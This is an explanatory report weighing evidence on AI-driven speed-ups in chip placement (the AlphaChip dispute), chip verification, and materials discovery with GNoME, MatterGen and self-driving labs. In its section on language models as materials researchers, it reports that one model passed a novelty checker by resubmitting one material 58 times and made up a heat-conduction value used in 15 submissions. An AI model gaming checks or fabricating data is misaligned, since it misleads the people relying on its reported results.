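Cheng and colleagues have since repeated their work with these objections in mind. In *An Updated Assessment*, which covers developments up to November 2025, they used the pre-trained model that Google released in August 2024. They raised the number of collecting programs to 256, citing Google's guidance that more would make training faster but not better, and kept the eight graphics processors that the same guidance recommends. They trained for up to 400 rounds, compared with the 200 that Google's instructions suggest, and added designs in 7-nanometre processes.

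They also improved the simulated annealing, which now runs 80 searches in parallel and periodically replaces the other layouts with copies of the best eight.

On Google's 7-nanometre version of Ariane, the researchers' AlphaChip run reached a cost of 0.761, slightly better than the 0.787 in Google's published example, which suggests that they had set it up correctly. Simulated annealing reached 0.750 with 14% less wire. It took 11 hours on 80 processor threads, while AlphaChip took 55 hours on eight graphics processors and 576 threads.

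The main comparison covered three designs, each in three manufacturing processes. Annealing had the best layout score in six of the nine cases and used less wire than the pre-trained AlphaChip in seven, though AlphaChip did better on signal timing in most cases. On the two larger designs, human experts beat AlphaChip in five of six cases when Cheng and colleagues compared the finished layouts. A commercial program from Cadence, another design software company, used the least wire in eight of the nine cases.

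The differences in speed were even larger. On BlackParrot, a processor with four cores, AlphaChip took 64 hours and the Cadence program took 20 minutes. Cheng and colleagues estimate that their hardware was about 2.6 times slower than the setup Google suggests, so AlphaChip would take about 25 hours on Google's setup. The human experts took less than 12 hours on each design. At the cloud prices Cheng and colleagues quote, the AlphaChip run would cost about $2,100 and the annealing run about $36, which is a minor difference for a company making a multi-billion-dollar chip, though it matters to a university.

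Goldie and colleagues had called it unfair to compare their method with commercial software released years later, so Cheng and colleagues also ran a 2019 version of the Cadence program on a 7-nanometre Ariane. The resulting layout had 13% shorter wires than AlphaChip's but somewhat worse timing.

Google was right that pre-training matters, though it wasn't enough to beat the older methods overall. On the two larger designs, the pre-trained model scored better than a network trained from scratch in all five cases where both finished learning. In the sixth, only the pre-trained model finished.

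I think this settles only part of the dispute. *An Updated Assessment* answers most of Google's objections for public designs, and on those designs AlphaChip offers no speed-up over good existing software. But nobody outside Google has tested it on TPU blocks, where pre-training on similar blocks might help more. Cheng and colleagues also left out a newer version of Google's code that combines reinforcement learning with another placement method, because they wanted to test the original claim. Kahng has a stake too, as the senior author of RePlAce, a program that AlphaChip outperformed according to the *Nature* paper.

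The editorial outcome favoured Google. *Nature* attached a warning note to the paper in September 2023 while it investigated, then removed the note a year later and published an addendum clarifying the methods. According to Goldie and colleagues, the journal had concluded that little needed correcting. But Cheng and colleagues reported that the data and code behind the paper were still not fully available in November 2025. A California judge tentatively refused in July 2023 to dismiss the claims in Chatterjee's lawsuit, according to Bloomberg's *Fired Google AI Engineer's Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023). The ruling did not decide whether his criticism of the paper was correct.

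### When a better score gives a worse chip

AlphaChip and simulated annealing both try to lower the same cost, which a computer can calculate quickly from a rough layout. The engineers care about the finished layout, after other software has placed every cell, routed every wire and adjusted the circuits. Cheng and colleagues measured both. These are their results for BlackParrot in the 45-nanometre process:

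| Method | Cost (lower is better) | Wire in finished layout | Total signal delay beyond the limit | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 m | 3,013 ns | 11 hours |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 m | 1,487 ns | 64 hours |
| Cadence program | 1.024 | 23.1 m | 356 ns | 20 minutes |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 m | 868 ns | 19 minutes |
| Human experts | 1.263 | 25.9 m | 322 ns | Under 12 hours |

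The human layout scored worst on the cost function and best on timing, and the reverse was true of the annealed layout. Anyone judging by the cost function alone would have picked the wrong layout here, though the reversal is not this clear on every design.

A placement program can lower the cost it is minimizing without producing a better chip, and timing is the clearest reason. A chip can run only as fast as its slowest signal path allows, but the program can lower the cost by shortening thousands of unimportant wires while lengthening the few that limit the clock. The cost also treats hundreds of cells as one cluster, so it can't show where each wire will end up. Later software may repair some weaknesses in a layout, such as moderate congestion, in which case a lower congestion score brings no benefit. On the larger designs, AlphaChip's layouts had better congestion scores than the human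 experts' layouts, but both sets finished with almost no routing errors.

To test how well the cost predicts final quality, Cheng and colleagues finished 30 good AlphaChip layouts of Ariane and compared their ranking by cost with their rankings after completion. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. If there are no ties, a correlation of τ means that the layout with the lower cost is also the better one in (1 + τ) ÷ 2 of all pairs. For wire length the correlation was 0.40, so the layout with the lower cost was better in 70% of pairs. For the slowest signal it was 0.05, or about 53% of pairs, which is hardly better than chance.

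In reply to an earlier version of this analysis, Goldie and colleagues said the correlation was weak but positive. That is a fair point, particularly as all 30 layouts already had low costs. The cost may well separate terrible layouts from decent ones, but it is much less useful for comparing decent ones, which is the comparison needed to support a claim of beating human experts.

Other AI placement programs have the same problem. In *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested six of them on 20 circuits, including general processors, graphics processors and AI chips. They carried each layout through to the finished design and measured its speed, power and area. The final results were unsatisfactory and often didn't match the intermediate scores. Wang and colleagues think the programs neglect regularity, such as lining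 up similar macros, and the order in which data passes through the parts of the circuit.

Much of the difference in results came from the choice of comparison, as it did in the fluid simulation papers with weak baselines. But in chip layout, even a fair comparison of which method reached the lowest cost score could have ranked the wrong method first.

### From specification to working chip

Macro placement is a small part of making a chip. The project starts with a specification of what the chip must do, how fast it must run and how much power it may use. In the logic design stage, engineers then write a detailed description of the circuits in a specialised programming language. Verification begins during this stage and continues for much of the project. The team simulates the design, runs software on it and sometimes proves mathematically that parts of it behave correctly.

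Other programs turn the description into a list of logic gates and connections, which the layout team arranges and wires together. Sending the finished layout to the factory is called tape-out. Manufacturing usually takes several months. Engineers then switch on the first chips, load software and look for faults, a stage called bring-up. A serious fault means correcting the design and manufacturing it again, which is called a respin.

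Human experts placed the macros of a block in less than 12 hours in Cheng and colleagues' tests, so even an instant method would have saved less than that each time. The benefit to a project could be larger, because engineers may repeat the step many times as the design changes and a better layout can save work later. It would speed up chip design only if the whole project finished sooner.

OpenAI has made the boldest claim about an overall schedule. In June 2026 it unveiled Jalapeño, a chip for running AI models, developed with the chip company Broadcom. OpenAI (2026) reported that the project took nine months from initial design to tape-out, which it believes is the fastest development cycle for an advanced, high-performance chip of this kind. *Jalapeño in Nine Months*, a commentary by the analyst firm Futurum Group, states that 18 to 24 months from concept to tape-out is normally considered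 fast. Against that baseline, the project would have reached tape-out 2 to 2.7 times as fast.

It is unclear how much of that came from AI. OpenAI's announcement credits close cooperation between its hardware and software engineers, Broadcom's expertise and the use of its own models to accelerate "parts of the design and optimization process". It doesn't name the parts or give the time saved on any of them. Broadcom had years of experience with custom AI chips, and a team designing for one customer's workloads can make decisions quickly.

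The two timelines also start at different points. Futurum Group's 18 to 24 months begin at the concept, whereas OpenAI counts from "initial design", which may have followed some planning. In 2025, Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI might be building its own chip* cited a report that the project had run into problems and that its planned launch had slipped from the second quarter of 2026 to the third at the earliest. In June 2026, engineering samples were running AI models in the laboratory at the intended speed and power, a good sign for bring-up. OpenAI was still measuring their final performance and planned the first deployment for the end of the year.

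### Verification and first-time success

The best data on ordinary projects come from a survey by Siemens, which sells chip design software, and Wilson Research Group. In the 2026 edition, people working on custom chips reported that functional verification, which means checking that the logic does what it should, took an average of 49% of project time. If nothing else changed, halving that time would shorten the average project by about a quarter.

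Only 5% of respondents on custom chip projects reported first-silicon success, meaning the first manufactured version was good enough to go into production, down from 14.4% in 2024. Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* had 320 such respondents, so the 5% represents about 16 people if all of them answered the question.

| Survey | First-silicon success | Projects behind schedule |
|---|---|---|
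| Historical level | About 30% | About two-thirds |
| 2022 | 24% | 66% |
| 2024 | 14% | 75% |
| 2026 | 5% | "Most" |

Harry Foster, the Siemens scientist who leads the study, gives the historical and 2024 figures in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*. The 2022 figures are from *Part 12* of Siemens' series of posts on that year's results.

Part of the decline may come from a change in who answered. Up to 2022, respondents came from industry lists, including members of Siemens' own training site. Since 2024, they have come from a commercial sample provider and been screened for relevant experience. Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* warns against comparing exact values from before and after this change. The 2024 and 2026 surveys used the same approach, which makes the latest drop harder to dismiss, although some questions in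 2024 had many missing answers. The 2026 sample also includes an especially large number of people who work on processors and AI chips, which are among the hardest chips to get right.

In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, Foster writes that the data do not establish a cause, but he thinks chips have become a different kind of problem. Nearly all now contain at least one processor that runs software, and many have safety or security requirements. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* says that a finished chip can fail because of the way its parts interact, even when each block is correct and passes every test. For example, the software might switch off a memory to save power just as a security check needs to read it. The power and security teams could each have tested their own part thoroughly without trying that combination.

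This limits the benefit of designing individual blocks faster. If AI lets a team write twice as many blocks in the same time, the team also has more interactions to check, and a mistake that isn't caught before manufacture can delay the chip by months.

### AI agents in design and verification

AI is already common in verification. In Siemens' *AI in Functional Verification*, 82.8% of the 604 participants, who include people working on reprogrammable chips, reported using it beyond trials and pilot projects. Only 9.0% described it as broadly integrated into their verification work. The most common uses were finding the causes of faults, writing tests and analysing which parts of a design the tests had covered. The survey defined AI to include older machine learning and optimisation methods, so the 82.8% does not measure how many teams use language models or agents.

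Participants most often named higher productivity and faster debugging as the benefits, but these are their own impressions, without a measured baseline. The main obstacles were connecting AI to existing tools, getting enough good data, and trusting or understanding the results; cost was not among them. AI may be saving many engineers time on particular tasks, but any savings so far have not been enough to stop first-silicon success from falling or to get most projects finished on schedule.

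Design software companies are now trying to link these tasks together. In September 2026, Synopsys unveiled Autopilot, a platform for developing chips autonomously. It has seven specialised AI agents that work alongside a customer's own models and data, according to *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026). Synopsys planned to make it generally available by the end of the year, so it is too early to know how it affects a complete project.

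Investors expect a lot from such systems. Members of the AlphaChip team founded Ricursive, which was valued at $4 billion after its first major funding round, according to Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese article for investors. The article also claims that AI is cutting chip design time from 18–24 months to less than a year. Its example is Jalapeño, but one chip from an unusually well-funded project is weak evidence for a claim about the whole industry.

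Huxiu considers access to data the main barrier for newcomers. Companies that build programming agents could use huge amounts of public code, but chip companies keep most real designs and the records of what went wrong with them in-house.

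## Materials predicted by computer

Materials scientists, like chip designers, often judge a design by a calculated score. For a crystal that nobody has made, the score is its energy, and a low energy suggests that the crystal could exist. Chemists still have to work out how to make the crystal and what to use it for.

News reports and research papers use the word "discovery" for four different results:

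- A predicted structure is a computer's proposal for which atoms a crystal contains and where they sit.
- A structure predicted to be stable is one whose calculated energy is lower than that of any known competing substance or mixture.
- A synthesised material exists in a laboratory, and measurements confirm its structure.
- A useful material does some job well enough, and cheaply enough, that someone wants it.

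The largest AI catalogues list hundreds of thousands of structures predicted to be stable. Laboratories testing such predictions have made new compounds a few at a time.

### Stability and the convex hull

Suppose two elements, A and B, form one known compound, AB. Researchers set the energy of the pure elements to zero and measure other energies relative to that, in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom. AB has an energy of −400 meV per atom, so the elements release energy when they combine.

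Now a program proposes a new crystal, A₃B. Its four atoms could instead form two atoms of pure A and one unit of AB, which has two atoms. The energy of that mixture is

(2 × 0 + 2 × (−400)) ÷ 4 = −200 meV per atom.

If density functional theory gives A₃B an energy of −150 meV, the compound lies 50 meV above the mixture and could release energy by separating into it. At −250 meV, it would lie 50 meV below the mixture, and the calculation would predict that A₃B is stable.

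The convex hull is a line through the stable substances on a graph of energy against the share of element B. All other substances lie above the line, and a crystal's height above it is called its energy above the hull. With three or more elements, the hull is a surface, but the comparison is the same. The hull is based only on crystals that somebody has thought of, so a new low-energy crystal can leave an older one above it.

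These calculations usually describe a crystal at absolute zero, while chemists make most inorganic materials in hot furnaces. At a temperature *T*, stability depends on the free energy,

*F* = *E* − *TS*,

where *E* is the energy and *S*, the entropy, is larger when the atoms can sit in more arrangements. If two elements share a set of positions at random in equal amounts, *TS* comes to about 76 meV per shared position at 1,000 °C. Two very similar elements save little energy by sorting themselves into a regular pattern, so at that temperature they mix. Chemists call the result a disordered phase. A calculation at absolute zero leaves out the entropy and can predict an ordered crystal that never forms.

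A predicted crystal may also fail to appear because its atoms move too slowly or because another compound forms first. And a crystal above the hull can last indefinitely, as diamond does. Diamond has a higher energy than graphite at ordinary pressure, but its atoms can't easily rearrange.

### GNoME

GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration) is a set of neural networks from Google DeepMind that estimate a crystal's energy. Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, used them to choose which crystals to put through a full calculation.

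The search began with known crystals. Software replaced some or all of one element's atoms with those of another, which produced more than a billion candidates over the whole project. The networks filtered out most of them, and software computed the energies of the rest using density functional theory. Those results became new training data, and the cycle ran six times. A second method started from a chemical formula alone. If the networks' predictions for a formula were promising, software tried 100 random arrangements of its atoms.

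In the first route, the share of structures reaching the full calculation that proved stable rose from less than 6% at the start to more than 80% by the end. The number of calculations per stable crystal therefore fell from at least 17 to about 1.25, a task speed-up of more than 13 times for that step. Merchant and colleagues compare their final rates with 1% in earlier work, which would make the gain larger.

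The search found 2.2 million structures with lower energies than their known competitors. Many of these competed with one another, so only 381,000 stayed on the updated hull. Together with the older crystals that remained, they brought the total to 421,000, up from 48,000. The new crystals also displaced at least 5,000 previously considered stable, and Merchant and colleagues expect future searches to displace some of theirs.

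Whether a crystal counts as stable also depends on the version of density functional theory used. When Merchant and colleagues recomputed some of their crystals with a more accurate version, 84% of those with two or three elements stayed stable. Aduru (2026), in *Chemistry-resolved disagreement between Materials Project-compatible PBE(+U) and r2SCAN stability verdicts*, broke the recalculations down by chemistry. About 13% of 139,541 crystals no longer counted as stable, and the share ranged from 4% in one group of metal compounds to 31% in one group of oxides containing metals such as iron. These percentages measure disagreement between the two methods rather than the error rate of either.

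### MatterGen

GNoME produces a long list of crystals, which researchers can search for a property they need. With Microsoft's MatterGen, the user specifies a property and the model generates crystals that might have it.

MatterGen is a diffusion model, the type of program behind many image generators. Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025), in *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, trained it on 607,683 crystals with low calculated energies. They scrambled each crystal in small steps, shifting its atoms, distorting its repeating unit and hiding which elements it contained, and trained a neural network to reverse the steps. To generate a crystal, the network starts from a random arrangement and removes the disorder step by step. The team then trained add-on components on crystals labelled with a property. These components steer each step of generation towards a requested value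 of that property.

Zeni and colleagues define a structure as "stable" if it is within 100 meV per atom of the hull. Of 1,024 structures that MatterGen generated, 75% met this definition, but only 3% lay below the hull. GNoME's 381,000 crystals had to be on the hull itself, so the two systems' success rates aren't comparable.

The clearest evidence of a speed-up comes from a search for crystals that are extremely hard to compress. Limited to 180 property calculations, MatterGen found 106 suitable structures, about 2.7 times the 40 found by screening a list of existing candidates with the same limit.

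Zeni and colleagues also tried to make some of the crystals. They generated 8,192 candidates for each of four target levels of resistance to compression, or 32,768 in total. Filters for novelty and stability cut these to 75, and experts picked four. The laboratory succeeded in making one, a tantalum chromium oxide with the formula TaCr₂O₆. Its target resistance was 200 gigapascals. Four measurements averaged 158, which is 21% below the target, with a maximum of 169. The team used the maximum because gaps in the powder sample had probably lowered the readings, and reported a result within 20% of the target.

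### Old compounds in new lists

Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, who have spent decades making new compounds in the laboratory, asked whether GNoME's crystals were credible, novel and useful. For *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery* (2024), they went through the first 250 entries in an online archive of the crystals, then ten random entries from the full list of 384,870.

They doubted many entries because the predicted crystals separate elements that would almost certainly mix. One entry, TbSmSeO₂, puts terbium and samarium in different positions, although they have the same charge and nearly the same size. If they mix, the crystal is a variant of a known lanthanum compound. The symmetry of the full list also suggests artificial ordering, which makes a crystal less symmetrical. The four most common symmetry types on the list account for about 34% of entries, and all four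 lack a centre of symmetry. Among known crystals, only one of the 24 most common types lacks a centre, and it covers 1% of structures.

To test novelty, Cheetham and Seshadri compared ten random entries from the list with the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main record of crystals identified by experiment, and found a close relative of every one. The sample is small, but this result would be unlikely unless at least three-quarters of the list had close relatives in the ICSD. To assess usefulness, they counted 18,138 entries containing promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements available only in tiny amounts, and another 23,529 containing technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together these make up about 11% of the list.

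They still considered the overall compositions credible and the approach sound, and they expected the list to contain some truly new compounds, though they hadn't found a striking one.

Merchant and colleagues, who published first, argued the opposite about novelty, reporting more than 45,500 new structural patterns, compared with 8,000 in an earlier database. Both findings could be right, because software can count an artificially ordered version of a known crystal as a new pattern. Their best evidence that the predictions are credible is that 736 of the structures matched crystals that experimenters had made independently. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) found 17 recently synthesised structures in a later, enlarged version of the list. These matches show that chemists can make some of the predicted crystals, but they are not evidence of faster discovery, because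 the chemists found these crystals without GNoME's help.

The same problem with disorder affects MatterGen's one synthesised crystal. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, matched it to a disordered tantalum chromium oxide first reported in 1971. Zeni and colleagues' novelty check missed the match, although the list they checked against included this compound and MatterGen's training data included three ordered versions of it. The predicted crystal has a repeating unit three times as long as the known compound's, because its tantalum and chromium atoms alternate in a fixed pattern.

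Juelsholt also reanalysed the published X-ray data. MatterGen had predicted one tantalum atom for every two chromium atoms, while the known compound has equal numbers of each. He calculated a ratio of 43 to 57, closer to the known compound. He traced the difference to the original analysis, which treated the atoms as motionless, but warned that his own figure could also be wrong because the paper gave too little detail about the instrument.

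Juelsholt did not contact Zeni and colleagues before publishing. Their paper had already described the sample as a disordered version of the prediction. They knew about the problem and had written a program to match ordered crystals with disordered ones, but it evidently doesn't catch every case. Juelsholt also searched MatterGen's other public predictions and found no more known compounds, apart from some iron-based oxides that Zeni's team had itself flagged as probably disordered. His paper undermines the showcase example but doesn't show that most of MatterGen's output was already known.

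### The catalogues and the history of discovery

Nguyen, Cao and colleagues (2026) make a broader comparison in *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery*. They described each of 167,500 crystals in the ICSD by a set of numbers, which placed crystals with similar structures close together on a map. Software divided the map into groups of neighbours, and the team added the crystals in order of publication to see when each group grew. The groups correspond to real episodes in science. For example, one group of copper oxide superconductors was empty until the field's founding discovery in 1986, then gained about 22 crystals a year.

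Most new compounds were closely related to known ones. Of 16,582 new formulas, 82.9% belonged to existing groups. The share of crystals that started a new group fell from 40.2% in the 1930s to 2.6% in the 2010s.

Nguyen and colleagues then froze the map at 2010 and placed other crystals on it, including real ones from after that date.

| Crystals placed on the map | Inside an existing group | Formula matches a crystal reported since 1980 |
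|---|---|---|
| Real crystals from after 2010 | 60.6% | – |
| MatterGen, 386 public structures | About 47% | 4.9% |
| GNoME, 5,000 public structures | 36.4% | 0% |
| Materials Project, predicted only | 35.8% | 21.8% |
| Alexandria, predicted only | About 24% | 1.9% |

The Materials Project and Alexandria are large databases of calculated crystal structures. GNoME's structures were no further from familiar ones than the Materials Project's were, so the gap is more between calculation and experiment than between AI and older methods.

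GNoME's zero for matching formulas could reflect extreme novelty, but it also fits Cheetham and Seshadri's description. About 77% of the GNoME sample used familiar ratios of atoms, such as those of rock salt, while 96% used combinations of elements absent from the modern record. A formula with five or six metals is nearly always new, even when the crystal is a familiar one with its elements shuffled. Distance on the map is also hard to interpret, because an unfamiliar crystal may be a real advance or impossible to make. The historical record can't show which, since chemists have mostly tried materials close to those they knew. The public GNoME sample is a small selection from the full list, and nobody has fully explained how Google DeepMind chose it.

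### From prediction to synthesis

A project led by the Toyota Research Institute shows the steps between predicting a material and making a sample. In *How the AI-assisted discovery and synthesis of a ternary oxide*, Montoya, Grimley and colleagues (2024) used their own search software, CAMD, which works in cycles like GNoME but with a simpler learning method. CAMD explored 192 combinations of two metals with oxygen. According to Dairaghi's *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*, the screening cost about $2.50 per compound identified, excluding the computing equipment.

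The researchers themselves made the next choices, dropping a combination containing toxic cadmium and others that chemists had already explored thoroughly, and keeping one with palladium because palladium is common in catalysts. That left six combinations, and they chose two predicted compounds from each. They tried to make each of the 12 by mixing and heating powders, and used X-ray diffraction, which reveals the spacing of atoms, to track what formed during heating.

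Five of the six combinations produced only known substances. The sixth, of calcium, ruthenium and oxygen, produced two unfamiliar phases. Isolating them took more rounds of heating and grinding, different starting powders and a wash to remove leftover calcium oxide. CAMD's predictions had helped identify a promising combination, since this one had among the highest counts of predicted near-stable crystals, but CAMD had predicted neither phase. Montoya and colleagues concluded that AI had "not yet truly accelerated" their work compared with an ordinary search, and would not do so until it helped with synthesis and with identifying the products.

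In the newest laboratory test, *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make a larger set of 34 three-element compounds that public databases list as stable or nearly so. They melted the ingredients together with an electric arc, a quick and cheap method, and reheated some samples for a week at 1,000 °C.

Six of the 34 formed the predicted ordered structure. Three of these were new compounds, one was a new composition of a structure already known for the same elements, and two had already been reported. Another two formed a different ordered structure, one of them new. Ten formed disordered versions of the predicted structure, and the other 16 gave mixtures, some other phase, or patterns the team couldn't identify.

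The results also show that small differences in calculated energy can be a poor guide to which compounds will form. TiPt₅Si formed as predicted, but TiPt₅Ge, which has germanium in place of silicon and a slightly larger predicted margin of stability, did not. A third compound, YCoSi, formed in a structure with a calculated energy 32 meV per atom higher than that of the predicted one. Some of the failed syntheses might succeed with another method, because arc melting suits some compounds better than others.

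Success rates in other tests range from almost everything to nothing:

| Predictions tested | Attempted | Formed as predicted | New compounds among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| One well-understood chemical family | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| Sulfides and selenides | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| CAMD's oxides, 2024 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| MatterGen, 2025 | 4 | 0 (one disordered version) | 0 |
| Database entries ranked by ease of synthesis, 2025 | 16 | 7 | 1 |
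| Three public databases, 2026 | 34 | 6 | 3 |

The ranked entries come from *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025). Di Gianluca and colleagues report that six of the paper's seven successes had appeared in earlier literature. They suggest that the search with 15 successes did well because chemists already had good intuition about which compounds in that family are stable. That search used ordinary calculations without machine learning, so the choice of chemistry seems to have mattered more than the sophistication of the software.

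### Language models as materials researchers

General-purpose language models can now run such searches themselves. *Material Discovery Bench*, a test by the company Discovered Materials, had seven models look for electrical insulators that conduct heat well. Chipmakers want such materials to stack memory and logic circuits without overheating them. A candidate had to meet several computed criteria, including limits on heat conduction, electrical behaviour and stiffness. It also had to be dynamically stable, meaning its atoms return to their places after a small disturbance. Diamond is dynamically stable but lies above the hull, so meeting this criterion doesn't show that a crystal lies on the hull.

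The models found an average of 1.3 to 4.0 new candidates per run, and more than 500 in total. Each model also had to write a recipe for making its material as a thin film. Only one recipe, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, was plausible enough for a reviewer to attempt. 81% of that model's 80 recipes were rated critically flawed, as were 96% of the 224 from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A language model graded the recipes against criteria written by experts, who also checked its judgments, so the exact percentages are less certain than the overall result. Newer versions have since replaced the models in the test.

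Checking for novelty was a problem here too. In an earlier run, Claude Fable 5 submitted one material 58 times by describing it with larger and larger repeating units, which the checking software accepted as new. MatterGen's tantalum chromium oxide had passed its novelty check with a tripled repeating unit, though nobody was trying to get around that check. Claude Fable 5 also made up a heat conduction value and used it in 15 submissions in a row.

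### Where AI has saved time

AI has sped up the search for candidate materials. By the end of its search, GNoME needed less than a thirteenth as many calculations to find each stable crystal as it did at the start. With the same number of calculations, MatterGen found 2.7 times as many suitable structures as screening did. Learned interatomic potentials also speed up the remaining simulations. None of these studies measured whether chemists now make new compounds sooner than they would without AI.

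A longer list of candidates doesn't help much when the laboratory is the bottleneck. At the success rate in Di Gianluca and colleagues' test, a team needs about 11 attempts for each new compound that forms as predicted, whether it chooses from a thousand candidates or a million. Doubling that rate through better selection would halve the number of attempts. Smit and Garcia (2026) argue in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery* that better selection takes chemical insight as well as AI, because data are scarce and synthesis is complicated.

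Some of that selection could take little effort. One existing model estimates the chance of disorder from a chemical formula alone. It gave a 90% chance to Hf₂MoIr, one of the ten compounds that came out disordered in the 2026 test, and skipping that compound would have saved a week of furnace time.

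## Making, testing and qualifying new materials

AI has identified millions of inorganic crystals predicted to be stable, but according to *From prediction to realization*, chemists had made only several hundred of them when it was published. Researchers are trying to make more of them by using models that predict which crystals chemists can make and robots that try recipes around the clock. A successful synthesis usually yields a few grams of powder, and turning that into a product takes years more.

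### Why synthesis is hard to predict

To make an oxide, a chemist usually grinds several powders together and heats them for hours. The recipe specifies the powders, temperature and time. Reactions start where two grains touch, and an unwanted compound may form there first, which can use up the ingredients or be so stable that the reaction stops. The outcome depends on how fast atoms move through each solid and where new crystals begin to grow, and nobody can simulate the whole process atom by atom.

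A crystal's energy above the hull is the same whatever the recipe, so it can't show which recipe will work. Schlesinger, Hjaltason and colleagues (2026), in *Thermodynamic assessment of machine learning models for solid-state synthesis prediction*, therefore scored recipes as well:

score = *w*₀Δ*G* + *w*₁*C*₁ + *w*₂*C*₂.

Δ*G* is the energy change when the ingredients form the target, and is negative if the reaction releases energy. *C*₁ compares the target with the most favourable rival product, and *C*₂ measures how readily the finished target reacts with leftover ingredients. The *w*s are weights, and a lower score is better.

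The published recipes for two known lanthanum compounds, LaNb₃O₉ and LaGaO₃, score 102 and 40, even though the compounds' energies above the hull, 31 and 33 meV per atom, suggest they are equally hard to make. The niobium compound's recipe scores higher because its ingredients release much more energy by forming a competing compound, LaNbO₄. Chemists have made both compounds, so a high score suggests a recipe may run into trouble but doesn't rule it out.

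A model could learn from past attempts to make compounds instead of calculating energies, but journals mostly publish the successful attempts. A compound missing from the databases may be impossible to make, or nobody may have tried. Developers usually treat known compounds as positive examples and use software to estimate which of the others are negative.

The lack of recorded failures also makes the models hard to evaluate. The usual test measures the share of known compounds that a model classifies as makeable, so a model that classified everything as makeable would score 100%. Four recent models scored about 80 to 90%. Schlesinger and colleagues tried a fifth model, which classified 98% of a set of invented materials as makeable.

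The team used the successes to set rough limits. Of 2,495 published reactions, 92% scored below 100 meV per atom, and most known crystals lie well within 100 meV of the hull, so a material beyond either limit is unlikely to be makeable by this route. The team used a generative model to produce 2,673 oxides, of which only 16% met both limits. Three of the four synthesis models classified between 50 and 77% of the oxides as makeable, including 39 to 66% of the 679 that were more than 200 meV above the hull. The fourth, SynthNN, classified 14% overall as makeable, but it also excluded three-quarters of the 136 materials on the hull and may be too strict.

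Nobody tried to make the invented oxides, so this test can't measure the true error rate. The limits also rest on calculations that leave out disorder and on recipes with only two solid ingredients. Still, approving most materials at 200 meV is hard to defend. Schlesinger and colleagues conclude that the models are probably no more useful than the energy calculations, which take hours per material, or minutes with a learned potential. An experiment takes days but is the only reliable test for now.

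### How a self-driving laboratory works

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the next experiment and robots carry it out. A machine that works through a fixed list of samples is automated but not self-driving. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces the self-driving design to Eve, a robot for early drug discovery that used the results of each round to choose the next.

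Suppose a laboratory wants the mixture of metals and the furnace temperature that give the best battery material. It repeats five steps:

1. A statistical model uses the results so far to predict how well each untested recipe will perform, and how uncertain each prediction is.
2. A selection rule picks the next recipe.
3. Robots weigh, mix and heat the ingredients.
4. Instruments measure the sample.
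5. The software adds the result to its data and updates the model.

The selection rule has to balance recipes that look good against recipes the model knows little about. A common choice is the recipe with the largest expected improvement:

expected improvement = average of max(0, *y* − best result so far),

where *y* ranges over the results that the model considers possible. Say the best result so far is 80. The model predicts 80 for recipe A, give or take 1, and 78 for recipe B, give or take 10. B is more likely than A to disappoint, but it could also be far better. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the expected improvement is about 0.4 for A and 3.1 for B, so the robot makes B.

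### Fewer experiments

Researchers measure the benefit by running two searches, one guided by AI and one by a reference method. The acceleration factor compares the number of experiments each needs to reach the same target:

acceleration factor = experiments needed by the reference ÷ experiments needed by the AI-guided search.

The enhancement factor compares their best results after the same number of experiments, *n*:

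enhancement factor = best AI-guided result after *n* experiments ÷ best reference result after *n* experiments.

For example, suppose a team wants an alloy with a strength of 900 megapascals. Random sampling first reaches it in the 60th experiment and the AI-guided search in the 10th, so the acceleration factor is 6. If random sampling's best alloy after ten experiments has a strength of 750 megapascals, the enhancement factor at that point is 900 ÷ 750, or 1.2.

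The acceleration factor depends heavily on the chosen target. In one project, a robot searched for 3D-printed structures that absorb a lot of energy before breaking. The acceleration factor over a grid search was 18 when the target was the best result from the grid, and 56 when it was the best result from the AI-guided search. The enhancement factor was only about 1.2, so the AI-guided search greatly reduced the number of experiments but only modestly improved toughness.

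*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews 42 studies with 63 benchmarks. The acceleration factors ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6, and tended to rise with the number of variables. With ten possible settings for each variable, two variables give a hundred combinations and six give a million, so a random search has far more poor options to try. The trend is loose, though, and searches with four variables gave factors from 1.4 to 100.

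The enhancement factor typically peaked after 10 to 20 experiments per variable. After that, the AI-guided search had little room to improve, and random sampling began to catch up.

### Random sampling is a weak baseline

Skilled chemists rule out most recipes before they start and learn from each result, rather than picking at random. Of the 33 acceleration factors that Adesiji and colleagues list, 25 are measured against random sampling, a grid or a similar spread of points, none of which uses earlier results to choose the next experiment. Another six compare one algorithm with another.

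Only two of these figures use a person as the reference, and both are 1.3. In one, random sampling beat the person. In the other, experts needed 13 or 14 trials to find the best temperature for a synthesis and the algorithm needed ten, but experts have little trouble adjusting a single variable.

People may fall further behind when there are more variables. The review also describes a test in which 50 expert chemists and an algorithm tried to raise the yield of a reaction with ten variables. The chemists' yields were 15% higher after five experiments, but the algorithm overtook them by the 15th. Within 50 experiments it had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found. The test is good evidence that an algorithm can beat experts at adjusting a known reaction. Neither this test nor the median of 6 against mostly unskilled references gives a general figure for the gain over a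 skilled person.

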